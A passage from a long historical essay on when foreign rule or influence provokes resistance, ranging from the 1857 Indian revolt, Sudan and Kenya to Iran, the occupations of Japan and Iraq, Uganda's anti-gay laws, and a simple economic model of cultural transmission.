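| Bombay infantry | 44.7% | 6 of 29 |
| Bombay light cavalry | 73.4% | 2 of 3 |

Muslims made up 37 per cent of the Madras infantry and had as much reason as Muslims in Bengal to object to pig fat, so a religious prohibition alone doesn't explain who mutinied. Connections to Hindustan explain it much better. Dasgupta (2007) describes how the Bengal Army asked sepoys going home on leave to recruit high-caste relatives and neighbours, so a rumour could spread through the same ties.

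But the table also creates a problem for David. Hindustani men usually caused the trouble in the Bombay Army, even though they served on Bombay's terms and under Bombay's officers, so grievances peculiar to the Bengal Army can't explain it. Yet most Bombay regiments stayed quiet even though nearly half their infantry came from Hindustan, so conditions in the Bengal Army probably mattered too. The simplest reading is that fear about religion spread through families and villages, and did the most damage in an army that was already unhappy.

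Some Indians fought for the British because they considered the alternative worse. The National Army Museum attributes the support of Sikh, Punjabi Muslim and Gurkha units partly to fear of a return to Mughal rule.

The rebels mixed religious and material complaints. The manifesto that Macmillan prints as *The Azamgarh Proclamation* opens by declaring that the "infidel and the treacherous English" are ruining Hindus and Muslims alike. Chaudhuri and Ray's *1857* lists the manifesto's complaints: high land taxes, British trading monopolies, the exclusion of Indians from well-paid office, imports that ruined artisans, and hostility to Hindu and Muslim religious teachers. It rejects the view that the revolt was a jihad. The rebels' commander at Delhi threatened death to anyone who slaughtered a cow at the Muslim festival of Eid, a considerable concession to Hindus.

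It is less clear what kind of society the rebels wanted. A proclamation from Bareilly, which the *Taranaki Herald* reprinted in 1858, promised that great and small would be equal in the holy war. The proclamation of Birjis Qadr, the boy the rebels made ruler of Awadh, assured high-caste Hindus and well-born Muslims that sweepers would never claim equality with them. The revolt meets Zürn and Alter's requirement of a backward-looking aim fairly well, since most of its leaders wanted to restore the Mughals and other old dynasties. Yet Joshi notes that rebels also drafted a short-lived constitution with elected leaders, which had no obvious precedent under those dynasties.

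### How far Victoria's government retreated

In August 1858 the Crown took over the Company's powers, and Lord Derby, the prime minister, drafted a proclamation for Queen Victoria. She objected to the first version and asked for one that expressed generosity and religious toleration. The proclamation, printed in full in *The Trial of the King of Dehli, and the Queen's Proclamation*, promised not to interfere in religion. Victoria also told Indian princes that she would honour their treaties and seek no more territory. She promised "due regard" for India's ancient customs and a pardon for most rebels who surrendered. Indians of any race or creed were to have impartial access to government office, but only "so far as may be".

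In Awadh, which had rebelled, Birjis Qadr's mother, Begum Hazrat Mahal, issued a reply challenging the promises in the Queen's proclamation. It survives as the National Archives of India's *Translation of a proclamation issued by the Begum*. The British historian who reprints the Queen's text nevertheless says that every class of Indian received it with the deepest enthusiasm. There were loyal addresses, including one published in The Gazette that notables in Bombay, which had not rebelled, signed within days.

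Britain retreated only partly. It stopped annexing princely states whose rulers left no heir, and became much warier of reforming Hindu and Muslim custom. But it kept the laws that had caused offence, and the widow remarriage act stayed in force until India repealed it in 1983. In 1891 the government even raised the age of consent for girls from ten to twelve, over loud protests from Hindu conservatives.

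Britain also made another revolt harder. A royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the war secretary, recommended at least one European soldier for every two Indians in Bengal, a mainly European artillery, and regiments that mixed men of different castes and regions. David observes that the army also improved its terms of service and showed no further sign of serious disaffection until the Second World War. He takes this as support for his view that service grievances caused the mutiny. But because Britain changed its religious policy, its garrison and its terms of service within a few years, the later calm can't show which change mattered most.

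### Revival without revolt

Some Indians who feared for their religion drew a different lesson from the defeat. In 1866 a group of Muslim scholars opened a seminary at Deoband, a town north of Delhi. They believed that Muslims had lost power because they had been untrue to their faith, and they meant to teach it properly. Khan had complained that government colleges had suddenly stopped teaching Islamic law and the sayings of the Prophet. Deoband put both subjects at the centre of its course.

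Deoband's organisation was much less traditional than its syllabus. Older schools had typically depended on a rich patron, or on a teacher who taught in a mosque or at home. Deoband raised small subscriptions from the public and had salaried staff, a fixed curriculum and regular examinations, much like a British college in India. Metcalf, in *The Madrasa at Deoband* (1978), notes that scholars had studied the school mainly because many of its teachers later became important in nationalist politics and opposed the creation of Pakistan. So a religious revival didn't have to lead to a demand for a religious state. The school was also less austere than its reputation. According to Metcalf's encyclopedia entry *Deoband* (1994), people said that its first principal recited the mystical poet Rumi silently for fear that his passion would set the forest on fire.

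Queen Victoria's promise not to interfere in religion probably helped the Deoband madrasa. Having declared religion a private matter, the government had little reason to interfere with the school. British officials would subsidise a madrasa only if it taught secular subjects as well as religious ones, and Deoband's founders preferred to do without the money.

Dayananda Saraswati, a wandering Hindu ascetic, founded the Arya Samaj ("society of nobles") in Bombay in 1875. He taught that the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, contained all truth, and that idol worship, child marriage and hereditary caste were later corruptions. Christian missionaries had been attacking the same customs for decades. Dayananda could therefore give up much of what they criticised while insisting that Hinduism was superior to Christianity. He attacked both Christianity and Islam in print. His followers later promoted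 the remarriage of widows, which had offended Hindus when the British legalised it.

The Arya Samaj grew fastest in Punjab. Its members ran newspapers and opened a school at Lahore in 1886 that taught English and science alongside Hindu subjects. They also devised a purification ceremony for bringing back people who had left Hinduism, a religion that had not traditionally sought converts. The census counted about 40,000 members in 1891 and over 240,000 in 1911.

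Both movements were religious revivals, and only part of their work was resistance to Britain. The Deobandis put much of their effort into correcting other Muslims' customs, and Dayananda quarrelled with Hindu priests at least as often as with missionaries. Neither movement threatened British rule in its first decades. Britain probably imposed no less on India in 1875 than in 1857, since by then it had more railways, schools, courts and troops there. But the failure of the 1857 revolt had made another look hopeless, and the government now left people more room to organise peacefully around their religion.

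### The Mahdi and the "Turks"

The revolt in Sudan began against Egypt, though it is often cited as a case of Islamic resistance to the West. Egypt's rulers, who were nominally subject to the Ottoman sultan, had conquered northern Sudan in 1820–21. The Sudanese called them Turks and resented their taxes, which soldiers often collected with whips. In June 1881 a Sufi teacher named Muhammad Ahmad announced that he was the Mahdi, the divinely guided leader whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. He said the Turks had abandoned true Islam, and told his followers to fight them and stop paying their taxes.

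Britain did not occupy Egypt until September 1882, more than a year later, so the Mahdi's first targets were fellow Muslims, whom he accused of bad government and bad religion. He later also suppressed the Sufi brotherhoods that competed with him.

Europeans were partly responsible for the grievances, though. In the 1870s Egypt's ruler, Ismail, hired British officers, including Charles Gordon, to suppress the slave trade. This hurt powerful merchants in northern Sudan, and some of them joined the Mahdi. The presence of Christian officials also made it easy to argue that the Turks had strayed from Islam. Europeans wanted to spread abolition as a value, but people experienced it as one more demand from a government they already hated. It is hard to say how much abolition added to the revolt, because taxation and harsh officials would have given the Mahdi plenty of followers anyway.

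Britain became more involved as the Egyptians lost. In November 1883 the Mahdists annihilated an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks. Britain then pressed Egypt to withdraw and sent Gordon to Khartoum to organise the evacuation. He stayed to defend the city, and the Mahdists killed him when they captured it in January 1885. The Mahdi died that June, but his successor held the country until 1898, when an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns killed some 10,000 of his men at Omdurman and lost about fifty of its own.

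The new rulers largely kept Christian missionaries from seeking converts in the Muslim north because they feared another Mahdi. During the First World War, British officials also courted the Mahdi's son, Abd al-Rahman, to help keep Muslims from siding with the Ottomans. He later became the patron of a party that wanted an independent Sudan, while its rivals wanted union with Egypt. For much of his career he found the British useful against the Egyptians, which is hard to explain if his father's movement was mainly a revolt against the West.

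In India in 1857, some Sikhs feared a Mughal emperor more than a British governor. A dominant power that conquers a region may gain allies among people whom the region's rulers had conquered earlier.

### The Kikuyu and the mission churches

The Kenyan dispute of 1929–31 was about the circumcision of girls. The Kikuyu, the colony's largest ethnic group, circumcised both boys and girls as they entered adulthood. For girls this meant cutting away part or all of the external genitals, which is now usually called female genital mutilation. Missionary doctors had seen it cause infections and injuries in childbirth. Most Kikuyu believed it made a girl a woman, fit to marry and to belong fully to her age group.

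Protestant missions, led by the Church of Scotland, had preached against the practice for over twenty years. In 1929 several of them required their teachers and church members to sign a declaration renouncing it, or to mark it with a thumbprint if they couldn't write. Those who signed also had to give up membership of the Kikuyu Central Association, a young political organisation that campaigned for the return of land taken for white settlers and had defended the custom. Teachers and church members therefore had to choose between loyalty to the church and loyalty to the association.

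Most people chose against the missions. By one often-repeated estimate, the main Scottish station lost about nine-tenths of its members within weeks, although many returned over the next few years. Crowds sang a mocking dance-song, the *muthirigu*, about missionaries, chiefs and stolen land. In January 1930 someone killed Hulda Stumpf, an American missionary who had firmly opposed the practice. A court found no evidence that she was killed for her opposition, though many settlers assumed she was.

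The differences between missions are the most useful evidence of why people left. Catholic missions did not demand the pledge and largely escaped the exodus, and Anglican stations that left the matter to local congregations fared better than those that enforced a ban. Since all these churches had been teaching European religion to the same people under the same colonial government, the ban itself probably drove most of the departures. But the missions attacked the custom and the political association together, so the departures don't show how many people would have left over circumcision alone. Some Kikuyu also suspected that the campaign was a scheme to get more land.

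Those who left seldom gave up Christianity or schooling. They founded independent churches and schools, where children could learn English and read the Bible without their parents renouncing circumcision. By 1939 there were 63 such schools with nearly 13,000 pupils. They relied on their community's money, as Deoband did, but unlike Deoband they taught much the same subjects as the missions.

The colonial government was more careful than the missionaries and refused to outlaw the practice, preferring education and milder forms of the operation. But it banned the *muthirigu* and jailed some of the singers. Jomo Kenyatta, the association's general secretary, had attended a Scottish mission school, but in *Facing Mount Kenya* (1938) he defended circumcision as inseparable from the rest of Kikuyu society. In the 1940s the independent schools became centres of nationalist organisation, and the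 government closed many of them after the Mau Mau uprising began in 1952. Kenyatta led Kenya to independence in 1963.

The land grievances and the association behind Kenyan nationalism were older than the circumcision dispute. But the dispute brought ordinary churchgoers, including many women, into a quarrel that had mainly occupied young men with some education, and it produced institutions that outlasted it.

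### Mass nationalism in India

In 1885 seventy-two delegates, many of them lawyers and journalists, founded the Indian National Congress in Bombay. For twenty years it mostly passed polite resolutions asking for more Indians in government. It often quoted Queen Victoria's promise of impartial access to office. Britain had made that promise to quieten the revolt of 1857, and now had to answer critics who cited it.

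The viceroy, Lord Curzon, helped turn this into a wider movement in 1905 by dividing the province of Bengal in two. He argued that nearly eighty million people were too many for one administration, and his officials wrote privately that a divided Bengal would also be politically weaker. Educated Bengali Hindus were furious. They organised a boycott of British goods, burned foreign cloth and opened schools outside government control. Campaigners took vows before the goddess Kali and sang a hymn that portrayed the motherland as a goddess. This religious symbolism drew in many Hindus who had no interest in council seats, but it put off many Muslims, some of whom had welcomed a new eastern province in which they were the majority. Britain reunited Bengali-speaking areas in 1911, which pleased the protesters but disappointed the Muslims who had welcomed the new province.

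In the same years Vinayak Savarkar, a young revolutionary, wrote a history that presented the revolt of 1857 as India's war of independence, fought for religion and self-rule. Chaudhuri and Ray think he understood the rebels' feelings better than most later historians, but they insist that the revolt was not a nationalist war in the modern sense. There is little sign of a continuous movement from the sepoys to Congress, but Savarkar's history allowed the new nationalists to claim the rebels as predecessors.

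The movement reached the villages on a large scale only after the First World War. In April 1919 troops at Amritsar fired on an unarmed crowd and killed 379 people by the official count. The following year Mohandas Gandhi called on Indians to leave government schools, courts and offices. He allied with Muslims, including scholars from Deoband, who were campaigning to save the Ottoman caliphate. By then many of the same people were involved in both religious revival and nationalism.

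Many historians trace the leadership of this movement to Britain's schools in India. In 1835 the British politician Thomas Macaulay proposed educating a class of Indians who would be English in their tastes and opinions and interpret between the British and the millions they governed. The schools produced such people, but the government then refused to promote them. It held the entrance examination for the senior civil service only in London until 1922, and in 1915 Indians made up about a twentieth of the service. Surendranath Banerjea passed the examination in 1869, but the government dismissed him five years later over what he and many others considered a minor error. He became a teacher, toured India to protest against the examination rules, and twice presided over Congress.

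This argument explains the leaders fairly well. Many of them knew English law and political thought thoroughly, and they complained more that Britain had not applied its principles to Indians than that it had imposed them. The argument explains much less about the peasants who followed Gandhi, few of whom had ever hoped for a post in the civil service. The political scientist Adria Lawrence has made a related argument about exclusion in the French empire.

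Exclusion didn't turn every educated Indian into a nationalist, either. In 1858 Khan argued that the root cause of the revolt was the absence of Indians from the Legislative Council. Britain began appointing a few Indians to the council in 1862, and Khan later joined it. But when Congress asked for elected members in the 1880s, he campaigned against the idea because he expected Hindus would always outvote Muslims in an elected council.

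## When did American influence provoke resistance, and when did it not?

After 1945 the United States spread its influence mostly through allied rulers, aid, military bases and public criticism, though it occasionally occupied a defeated country. Iranians overthrew the shah, whom the United States had supported for decades. American officials rewrote the institutions of both Japan and Iraq, but large numbers of people took up arms against them only in Iraq. When Western governments threatened to cut aid to Uganda over an anti-gay bill, Ugandan politicians denounced the threat as colonialism.

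### How America became the enemy in Iran

Many Iranians' distrust of the United States dates from August 1953, when the CIA and British intelligence helped royalist officers overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. He had nationalised the British-owned oil industry and wanted the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, to reign without governing. Mosaddegh was ruling through emergency powers by the end, but his ideal of a sovereign parliament was closer to American political principles than the shah's was. The clergy were not yet united against America, and several prominent clerics who had broken with Mosaddegh welcomed his fall.

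In January 1963 the shah held a referendum on reforms he called the White Revolution. They transferred land from big landowners to peasants, gave women the vote and sent young conscripts to teach villagers to read. According to the State Department's official history, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations encouraged the reforms to strengthen Iran's internal security. Khomeini, then teaching in the seminary city of Qom, was already campaigning against the government. The previous October he and other clerics had attacked a law that let women and non-Muslims stand for local assemblies, which the government then withdrew.

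Khomeini's *Islam and Revolution* (1981) collects his writings and speeches. In a speech from June 1963, he said that the secret police had told preachers not to discuss the shah, Israel or the danger to Islam. He replied that his whole quarrel with the government was about these three subjects, which did not include the United States. Police arrested him two days later, and soldiers shot protesters in several cities. His translator, Hamid Algar, who supported the revolution, says at least 15,000 people died, but most later estimates are far lower.

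America became a main target in Iran in October 1964, when parliament gave American military personnel and their dependants diplomatic immunity, which the United States had been requesting since 1962. Less than two weeks later, parliament accepted $200 million in American bank credit for weapons, and critics said the immunity had been granted in exchange for the loan. Khomeini said that anyone who ran over an American's dog would be prosecuted, but that if an American cook ran over the shah, nobody could do anything to him.

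The government's secrecy made things worse. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State*, the prime minister, Hasan Ali Mansur, reportedly assured the Senate, falsely, that the law excluded dependants and covered only offences committed on duty. When an American diplomat raised this with him, Mansur offered to amend the official record but refused any further public discussion.

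Khomeini based much of his speech on national independence and constitutional law. In *Speech Number Sixteen*, the complete translation, he argues that the deputies owed their seats to armed force, that the constitution required clerics to supervise legislation, and that an earlier parliament had defied a Russian ultimatum. But he also complained that girls and boys had wrestled together in Shiraz and that women were teaching in boys' schools. The shah exiled him within days. In January 1965, State Department analysts warned that his views reflected widespread opposition to the government, though their colleagues disagreed about how widespread it was.

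Jalal Al-e Ahmad, a novelist and former communist, had meanwhile popularised a name for a broader unease about Western influence. His essay *Gharbzadegi* (1962), often translated as "Westoxification", compares that influence to insects that eat wheat from the inside and leave the husk standing. He thought Iranians bought Western machines without learning to build them, and copied Western manners without understanding the ideas behind them. He wanted Iranians to master the machines rather than reject them. He had translated Camus and Sartre into Persian, so he was not closed to Western thought, but he came to admire the clergy for imitating the West less than other educated Iranians did. The essay gave secular intellectuals a complaint they could share with clerics.

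In January 1978, a week after President Carter praised the shah in Tehran, a newspaper printed a government-supplied article calling Khomeini an agent of foreign powers. Security forces killed protesters in Qom, and mourning ceremonies for the dead became new protests. By the end of the year, strikes had stopped most oil exports. The shah left Iran in January 1979.

### Did Iranians reject American power or American values?

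The coalition against the shah included liberals, Marxists and Mosaddegh's old supporters as well as clerics, and crowds chanted for "independence, freedom, Islamic Republic". The Marxists and liberals opposed a dictatorship and the foreign power behind it, and could hardly object to Western ideas as such. Graham Fuller, a former CIA officer, warns Americans not to assume that people who oppose US policies also oppose the values the US invokes. He adds in *America's Uncomfortable Relationship With Nationalism* (2006) that Islamist movements are often as nationalist as religious in their dealings with the United States.

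Still, Khomeini rejected some liberal values in themselves. Two years before the immunity law, he campaigned against letting women and non-Muslims stand for office. In March 1979 thousands of women marched in Tehran against compulsory veiling, which his government later imposed. But the Islamic Republic kept women's right to vote, which he had opposed in the early 1960s.

Resentment of American support for the shah probably explains why so many different people joined the revolution, but Khomeini's religious programme better explains what the winners did with power. The resentment and the religious programme also reinforced each other. Algar writes that many Iranians saw the White Revolution as an American imposition meant to increase the shah's power and wealth. If so, American sponsorship made even popular reforms harder to defend.

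In October 1979 Carter admitted the exiled shah to the United States for medical treatment. Militant students, many of whom feared a repeat of the 1953 coup, seized the American embassy. The next day Khomeini called the United States the "Great Satan". In Iran Data Portal's *Speech (on American conspiracies)* (1979), he accuses it of gathering devils inside and outside Iran against the revolution. His accusation was about American plots and had little to do with American beliefs.

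### Why did almost nobody fight the occupation of Japan?

In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, judged the Japanese government's draft constitution too conservative, so his staff wrote another in about a week. Their draft reduced the emperor to a symbol, made the people sovereign, renounced war and guaranteed women equal rights. The Americans had already ended government support for state Shinto, the official cult that taught reverence for a divine emperor. Under a 1946 law the government bought farmland from landlords and sold it cheaply to tenants, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth.

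These measures affected religion, property and the family at once. Rome and Britain had faced revolts over smaller changes, but no organised armed resistance developed in Japan. An insurgency would have been hard to hide, but the lack of criticism of the Americans in newspapers isn't good evidence that people were content, because occupation censors suppressed it.

Total defeat may delay resistance to an occupier without preventing it permanently. Defeat is the obvious explanation for why Japan resisted the American occupation so little. The war had killed about three million Japanese and burned most of the large cities, and many survivors blamed their own generals. But the Romans also crushed Judaea in AD 70, and it rose in another great revolt two generations later. The Americans handed back power in 1952, so we can't know how long Japan would have accepted the occupation.

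The emperor also helped limit resistance. In August 1945 Hirohito told his subjects by radio to "endure the unendurable", and he sent princes abroad to make sure commanders obeyed. MacArthur protected him from prosecution and warned Washington that indicting him might require a million troops. MacArthur had reason to exaggerate, because he had already decided to work with the emperor. Still, Japanese soldiers had been fighting in Hirohito's name, so his order to stop must have carried unusual weight. Hirohito publicly disclaimed divinity on New Year's Day 1946, which made it harder to accuse the Americans of attacking him when they dismantled the imperial cult.

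MacArthur's headquarters governed Japan mostly by giving orders to its ministries. Few of the occupiers spoke Japanese, and most Japanese continued to deal with their own country's policemen, teachers and tax collectors. Japan's parliament debated and passed the new constitution as an amendment to the old one. This was a form of indirect rule, even though the reforms were drastic.

Conservative politicians also had reason to cooperate because they feared communism more than they disliked the Americans. Prince Konoe, a former prime minister, had warned Hirohito in February 1945 that prolonging the war risked a communist revolution. Fear of the Soviet Union helps explain the later alliance, but it explains less about the early calm among ordinary people, many of whom were joining left-wing unions.

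Many of the reforms also had Japanese supporters. Party politicians had led most cabinets in the 1920s, all adult men had won the vote in 1925, and officials in the agriculture ministry had been drawing up land reform plans for years. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, Belfer Center, 2012) attributes the success partly to an industrial economy and little ethnic or linguistic diversity, and finds that previous experience of democratic government also improves the odds.

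Many Japanese people later resisted American power. In 1960, hundreds of thousands demonstrated against a revised security treaty that kept American bases in the country. Many of the demonstrators also defended the American-drafted constitution because it renounced war.

### Why was Iraq different?

In 2003 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in about three weeks. That May Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation authority, barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, including teachers who had joined the party mainly to advance their careers. Bremer also dissolved the army, which put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. Some of them joined the insurgency, and former officers brought it valuable skills.

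The Americans had abolished Japan's army too, and it was many times larger. But Japan's own military ministries brought the soldiers home and discharged them, with the emperor's authority behind them. The American purge removed about 200,000 people from public life, most of them military officers, but left most of the civil service in place. Dissolving an army therefore doesn't have to start an insurgency, but it is much more dangerous when nobody the soldiers respect tells them to go home and the occupier is dismantling the rest of the state at the same time.

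Resistance began before Bremer's orders, so they can't be its only cause. In late April 2003 American soldiers in Fallujah fired on people protesting against their presence in a school and killed more than a dozen. Sunni Arabs, who had dominated Saddam's government, also expected to lose power to the Shia majority whatever Bremer did. The insurgents included nationalists, former Baathists and jihadists, some of them foreign, who agreed on little except that the Americans should leave.

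Shia leaders disagreed about how to oppose the occupation. The militia of Muqtada al-Sadr, a young cleric, rose up in April 2004 after the authorities closed his newspaper. Ali al-Sistani, the country's most senior Shia cleric, never called for a war against the Americans. In June 2003 he ruled that only an elected assembly could write Iraq's constitution, while Bremer wanted to begin with appointed drafters. In January 2004 tens of thousands marched for elections, and in 2005 Iraqis elected an assembly to write the constitution. Sistani held the Americans to a principle they professed, much as the Indian National Congress had quoted Queen Victoria to the British.

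Most Iraqi Kurds welcomed the American invasion in 2003. They had governed much of northern Iraq since 1991 under the protection of American aircraft, and they wanted Saddam Hussein gone. The insurgency remained weak in their region, although the United States had overthrown their national government too.

Downes and Monten find that foreign-imposed regime change rarely improves democracy. They stress that the invasion of Iraq set off fighting between Sunnis and Shias and made compromise much harder. They cite a conservative estimate of over 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths after a decade of war. Iraqis killed many of these people in a struggle over who would rule, so the total is a poor measure of backlash against the United States, let alone against its values.

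Comparing two occupations can't show which of Japan's advantages mattered most. Iraq had deeper sectarian divisions, a weaker economy and no counterpart to Hirohito. The occupiers could not have changed those things in 2003, but they could have kept more of the army and the civil service.

### Uganda's two American campaigns

British colonial law first criminalized gay sex in Uganda, and the independent state kept the ban. In March 2009 American conservative activists, including the evangelical Scott Lively, spoke in Kampala at a seminar on what they considered the homosexual threat to the family. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that David Bahati, a member of parliament, wrote a much harsher bill soon afterwards. Some versions included the death penalty. The council argues that evangelical campaigners successfully presented hostility to gay people as opposition to neocolonialism,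 even though foreigners were promoting that hostility.

Western governments condemned the bill and threatened to cut aid. President Yoweri Museveni distanced himself from it at first, but he signed it in February 2014. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda thought Barack Obama's public threat was "the very reason" Museveni signed (quoted in Keen's 2025 review, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*). The threat can't explain why the bill existed or was popular, since Bahati wrote it before the threats began and most Ugandans already disapproved of homosexuality. It may explain why Museveni signed, though he also needed the support of his party, which wanted the law, for the next election.

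The United States then cut some funding, imposed sanctions on certain Ugandans and cancelled a military exercise. In August 2014 Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled the act because parliament had passed it without a quorum. The Chicago Council partly credits foreign pressure for the annulment, but Ugandan activists and politicians brought the case. Foreign pressure may therefore have contributed to both the law's signing and its annulment.

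Dasandi (2022), in *Foreign aid donors, domestic actors, and human rights violations*, writes that public threats to cut aid over human rights abuses are especially likely to backfire when citizens already support the abuse, or when they suspect the donor of acting in its own interests or trying to please its own voters. A private threat may work better because a leader can give in without looking weak at home. Public threats can also overshadow local activists, since foreign governments then appear to be leading the campaign.

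In 2023 Uganda's parliament passed a second Anti-Homosexuality Act, with life imprisonment for gay sex and the death penalty for what it calls aggravated homosexuality. The World Bank (2023) said the act "fundamentally contradicts" its values and halted new lending. The government called this unjust and hypocritical, according to *World Bank halts new Uganda loans over anti-LGBTQ+ law*. In 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down a few provisions but upheld the rest. The Bank resumed lending in June 2025 without waiting for repeal, after deciding that its measures to prevent harm in its own projects were satisfactory (Reuters, *World Bank to resume Uganda funding after halt over anti-LGBT law*, 2025). Its outgoing country manager has since said that business with Uganda is back to normal, according to Erasing 76 Crimes' *World Bank says all Ugandans must benefit from its financing*.

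The act was still in force in late 2026. In February police arrested two women accused of kissing in public, and the authorities did not drop the case until July (Joto La Jiwe, *Ugandan authorities drop case against two women accused of kissing in public*, 2026). In September the same correspondent listed the legislation among the reasons for Uganda's poor rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy (*Uganda's 'Not Free' rating partly due to anti-LGBT laws*, 2026). Uganda has also passed a law giving the state broad powers against what it considers unlawful foreign interference, according to *New Uganda law targets donor funds from abroad* (2026).

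Americans campaigned both for and against gay rights in Uganda, and each side had Ugandan allies, so it is misleading to describe all this as Ugandans resisting American values. Devex's *How foreign aid supported anti-LGBTQ+ advocates in Uganda* describes a 2023 report that found that donors including the United States and Britain had given at least $75 million since 2014 to organisations that opposed gay rights there. That doesn't mean donors paid for the campaigning, but they were inconsistent. Ugandan pastors and politicians had their own reasons for wanting the law, and they could call the foreign campaign for gay rights imperialism while treating the foreign campaign against them as a defence of African tradition.

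The same argument may arise in Ghana. Its parliament passed a bill in May 2026 that punishes people for identifying as gay, and its finance ministry warned that signing the bill could cost the country $3.8 billion in World Bank financing, according to Africa Confidential's *Parliament's anti-LGBTQ law risks $3.8bn in World Bank financing* (2026). Ghanaian politicians who support the bill can point out that the Bank resumed lending to Uganda even though Uganda did not repeal its own law.

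### When does outside criticism backfire?

Terman argues that the relationship between critic and target matters most. In an essay for Public Seminar, she explains that a government has reason to listen to an ally, whose friendship it values, but can gain prestige at home by defying a rival. Governments seldom criticise their allies, because they have more to lose, and readily criticise their rivals, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. Her evidence includes cross-national data, survey experiments and a case study of Iran. She concludes that foreign condemnation led Iranian officials to defend stoning as essential to their religious authenticity and independence.

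Uganda is one of her main examples of backlash, but it does not fit the distinction between allies and rivals well. It was an American military partner and received large amounts of aid, so criticism from Washington should have been more likely to work there than in most countries. She also argues that when the public associates human-rights pressure with domination, a leader who gives in seems to be bowing to foreigners. This explains the case better. A dependent ally may be especially sensitive to that charge.

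She also tested Americans. They largely supported international criticism of human-rights abuses unless it was aimed at the United States, in which case it made them less willing to act on human rights. The reaction is evidently not limited to poor countries or former colonies.

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, distinguishes guilt about an act from shame about a flaw in the person or group. People who feel guilty can stop the act and make amends, but a flaw may seem impossible to fix, so shame more easily produces anger or denial. Religious and political leaders can then recruit people to defend the group, and the resistance may outlast the original dispute if it hardens into organisations and ideology. Snyder examined ten recent reports by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, and all of them concerned abuses that reflected widespread public attitudes, so even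 careful criticism of a government can sound like contempt for its people.

Snyder thinks shaming can work when it is respectful, targets particular conduct, and comes from insiders or from outsiders whom people admire. His example is the campaign against foot-binding in China. Christian missionaries pressed for reform among Chinese who were not strongly attached to tradition. Chinese nationalists, who admired Western technology but not everything else about the West, argued that the custom made their country look barbaric. The missionaries could not have made this appeal to national pride alone.

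The evidence from larger studies is mixed. openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* reports that an analysis of more than 400 actions by human-rights organisations found that public criticism improves governments' behaviour under the right conditions. Snyder cites related work suggesting that criticism works best where domestic groups are already resisting. In Lebanon, Dan Corstange and Nikolay Marinov found that partisan foreign statements polarised public opinion, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *On Local Backlash to Foreign Human Rights Pressure*. Comparing allies with rivals is also difficult, because a government may choose to criticise the rivals least likely to change anyway.

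A survey experiment in Uganda casts some doubt on the idea that people resist criticism mainly because the critic is foreign. Lyon, in *Value Similarity and Norm Change*, showed participants messages supporting gay rights from either African or Western sources. Neither changed their beliefs or behaviour, and both damaged the reputation of the countries they came from. Participants seem to have objected to the message itself, whoever sent it, though one message is a weak test of what years of argument might do.

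## Why does forced assimilation sometimes strengthen the identity it targets?

Governments that want to change a people's identity often start with the children, because schools are easier to control than homes. Parents may respond by doing more to pass on that identity at home. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, 2001) sets out a simple model of how parents pass on their values. In this model, a ban can make children more likely to keep the identity it targets, even if the ban angers nobody and changes nobody's mind.

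### The model

Suppose a child can end up with either the parents' identity or the majority's. With probability *d*, the parents succeed in passing on their own. If they fail, the child copies someone at random from the surrounding society, and that person shares the parents' identity with probability *q*. The chance that the child keeps the parents' identity is therefore

*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

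Raising *d* takes effort. Let *V* be how much more the parents value a child who shares their identity than one who doesn't, and let the effort cost *d*²/2, so that each further increase costs more than the last. The parents choose *d* to make *PV* − *d*²/2 as large as possible. A small increase in *d* is worth *V*(1 − *q*) to them and costs *d*, so they stop when the two are equal:

*d* = *V*(1 − *q*), which gives *P* = *q* + *V*(1 − *q*)².

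Parents do less to pass on their identity when it is common around them, since the child would probably pick it up anyway. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) calls this cultural substitution.

Now suppose the government closes the minority's schools, which cuts *q* from 0.3 to 0.1.

| How much parents care (*V*) | Share around the child (*q*) | Parents' effort (*d*) | Chance the child keeps the identity (*P*) |
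|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Both sets of parents try harder after the closure. When *V* is 0.4, their extra effort doesn't make up for the lost schools and assimilation works, but when *V* is 0.9, it more than makes up for them and the policy backfires. For this cut, the policy backfires when *V* is above 0.625.

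A small cut in *q* backfires if *d* is already above one half. The cut lowers the child's chance of keeping the identity by (1 − *d*) times the size of the cut, because society matters only if the parents fail, but the parents' extra effort restores *d* times that size. Parents with a *V* below 0.5 never reach a *d* that high. Parents with a *V* of 0.9 reach it only if their group is a minority. If the government cuts *q* from 0.8 to 0.5, for example, their *P* falls from about 0.84 to 0.73. In the model, then, forced assimilation is most likely to backfire against small, committed minorities.

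The same mechanism can keep both identities alive for generations, because parents try harder to pass on their identity when their group is shrinking. If their effort were fixed, the group that was slightly better at this would eventually absorb the other.

The model leaves out a lot. Each family has one parent and one child, and parents judge the child's life only by their own values. The child must take one identity or the other, but the independent Kikuyu schools taught the Bible without asking anyone to give up circumcision. *V* is fixed, so the model can't describe parents who lose interest in an old language because a new one leads to better jobs, or parents who become more determined because of a ban. In the model, the government also can't raise the cost of effort at home, for instance by fining people. The original model defines *q* as the group's share of the whole population, which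 closing a school doesn't change, so here *q* has to mean the group's share of the people a child learns from.

### Banning German in Ohio and Indiana

The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka tested these ideas by studying German-Americans in *Backlash: The Unintended Effects of Language Prohibition in U.S. Schools after World War I* (2016). They were a minority in a powerful country rather than a people under foreign rule, but their case allows a much cleaner comparison than most imperial history.

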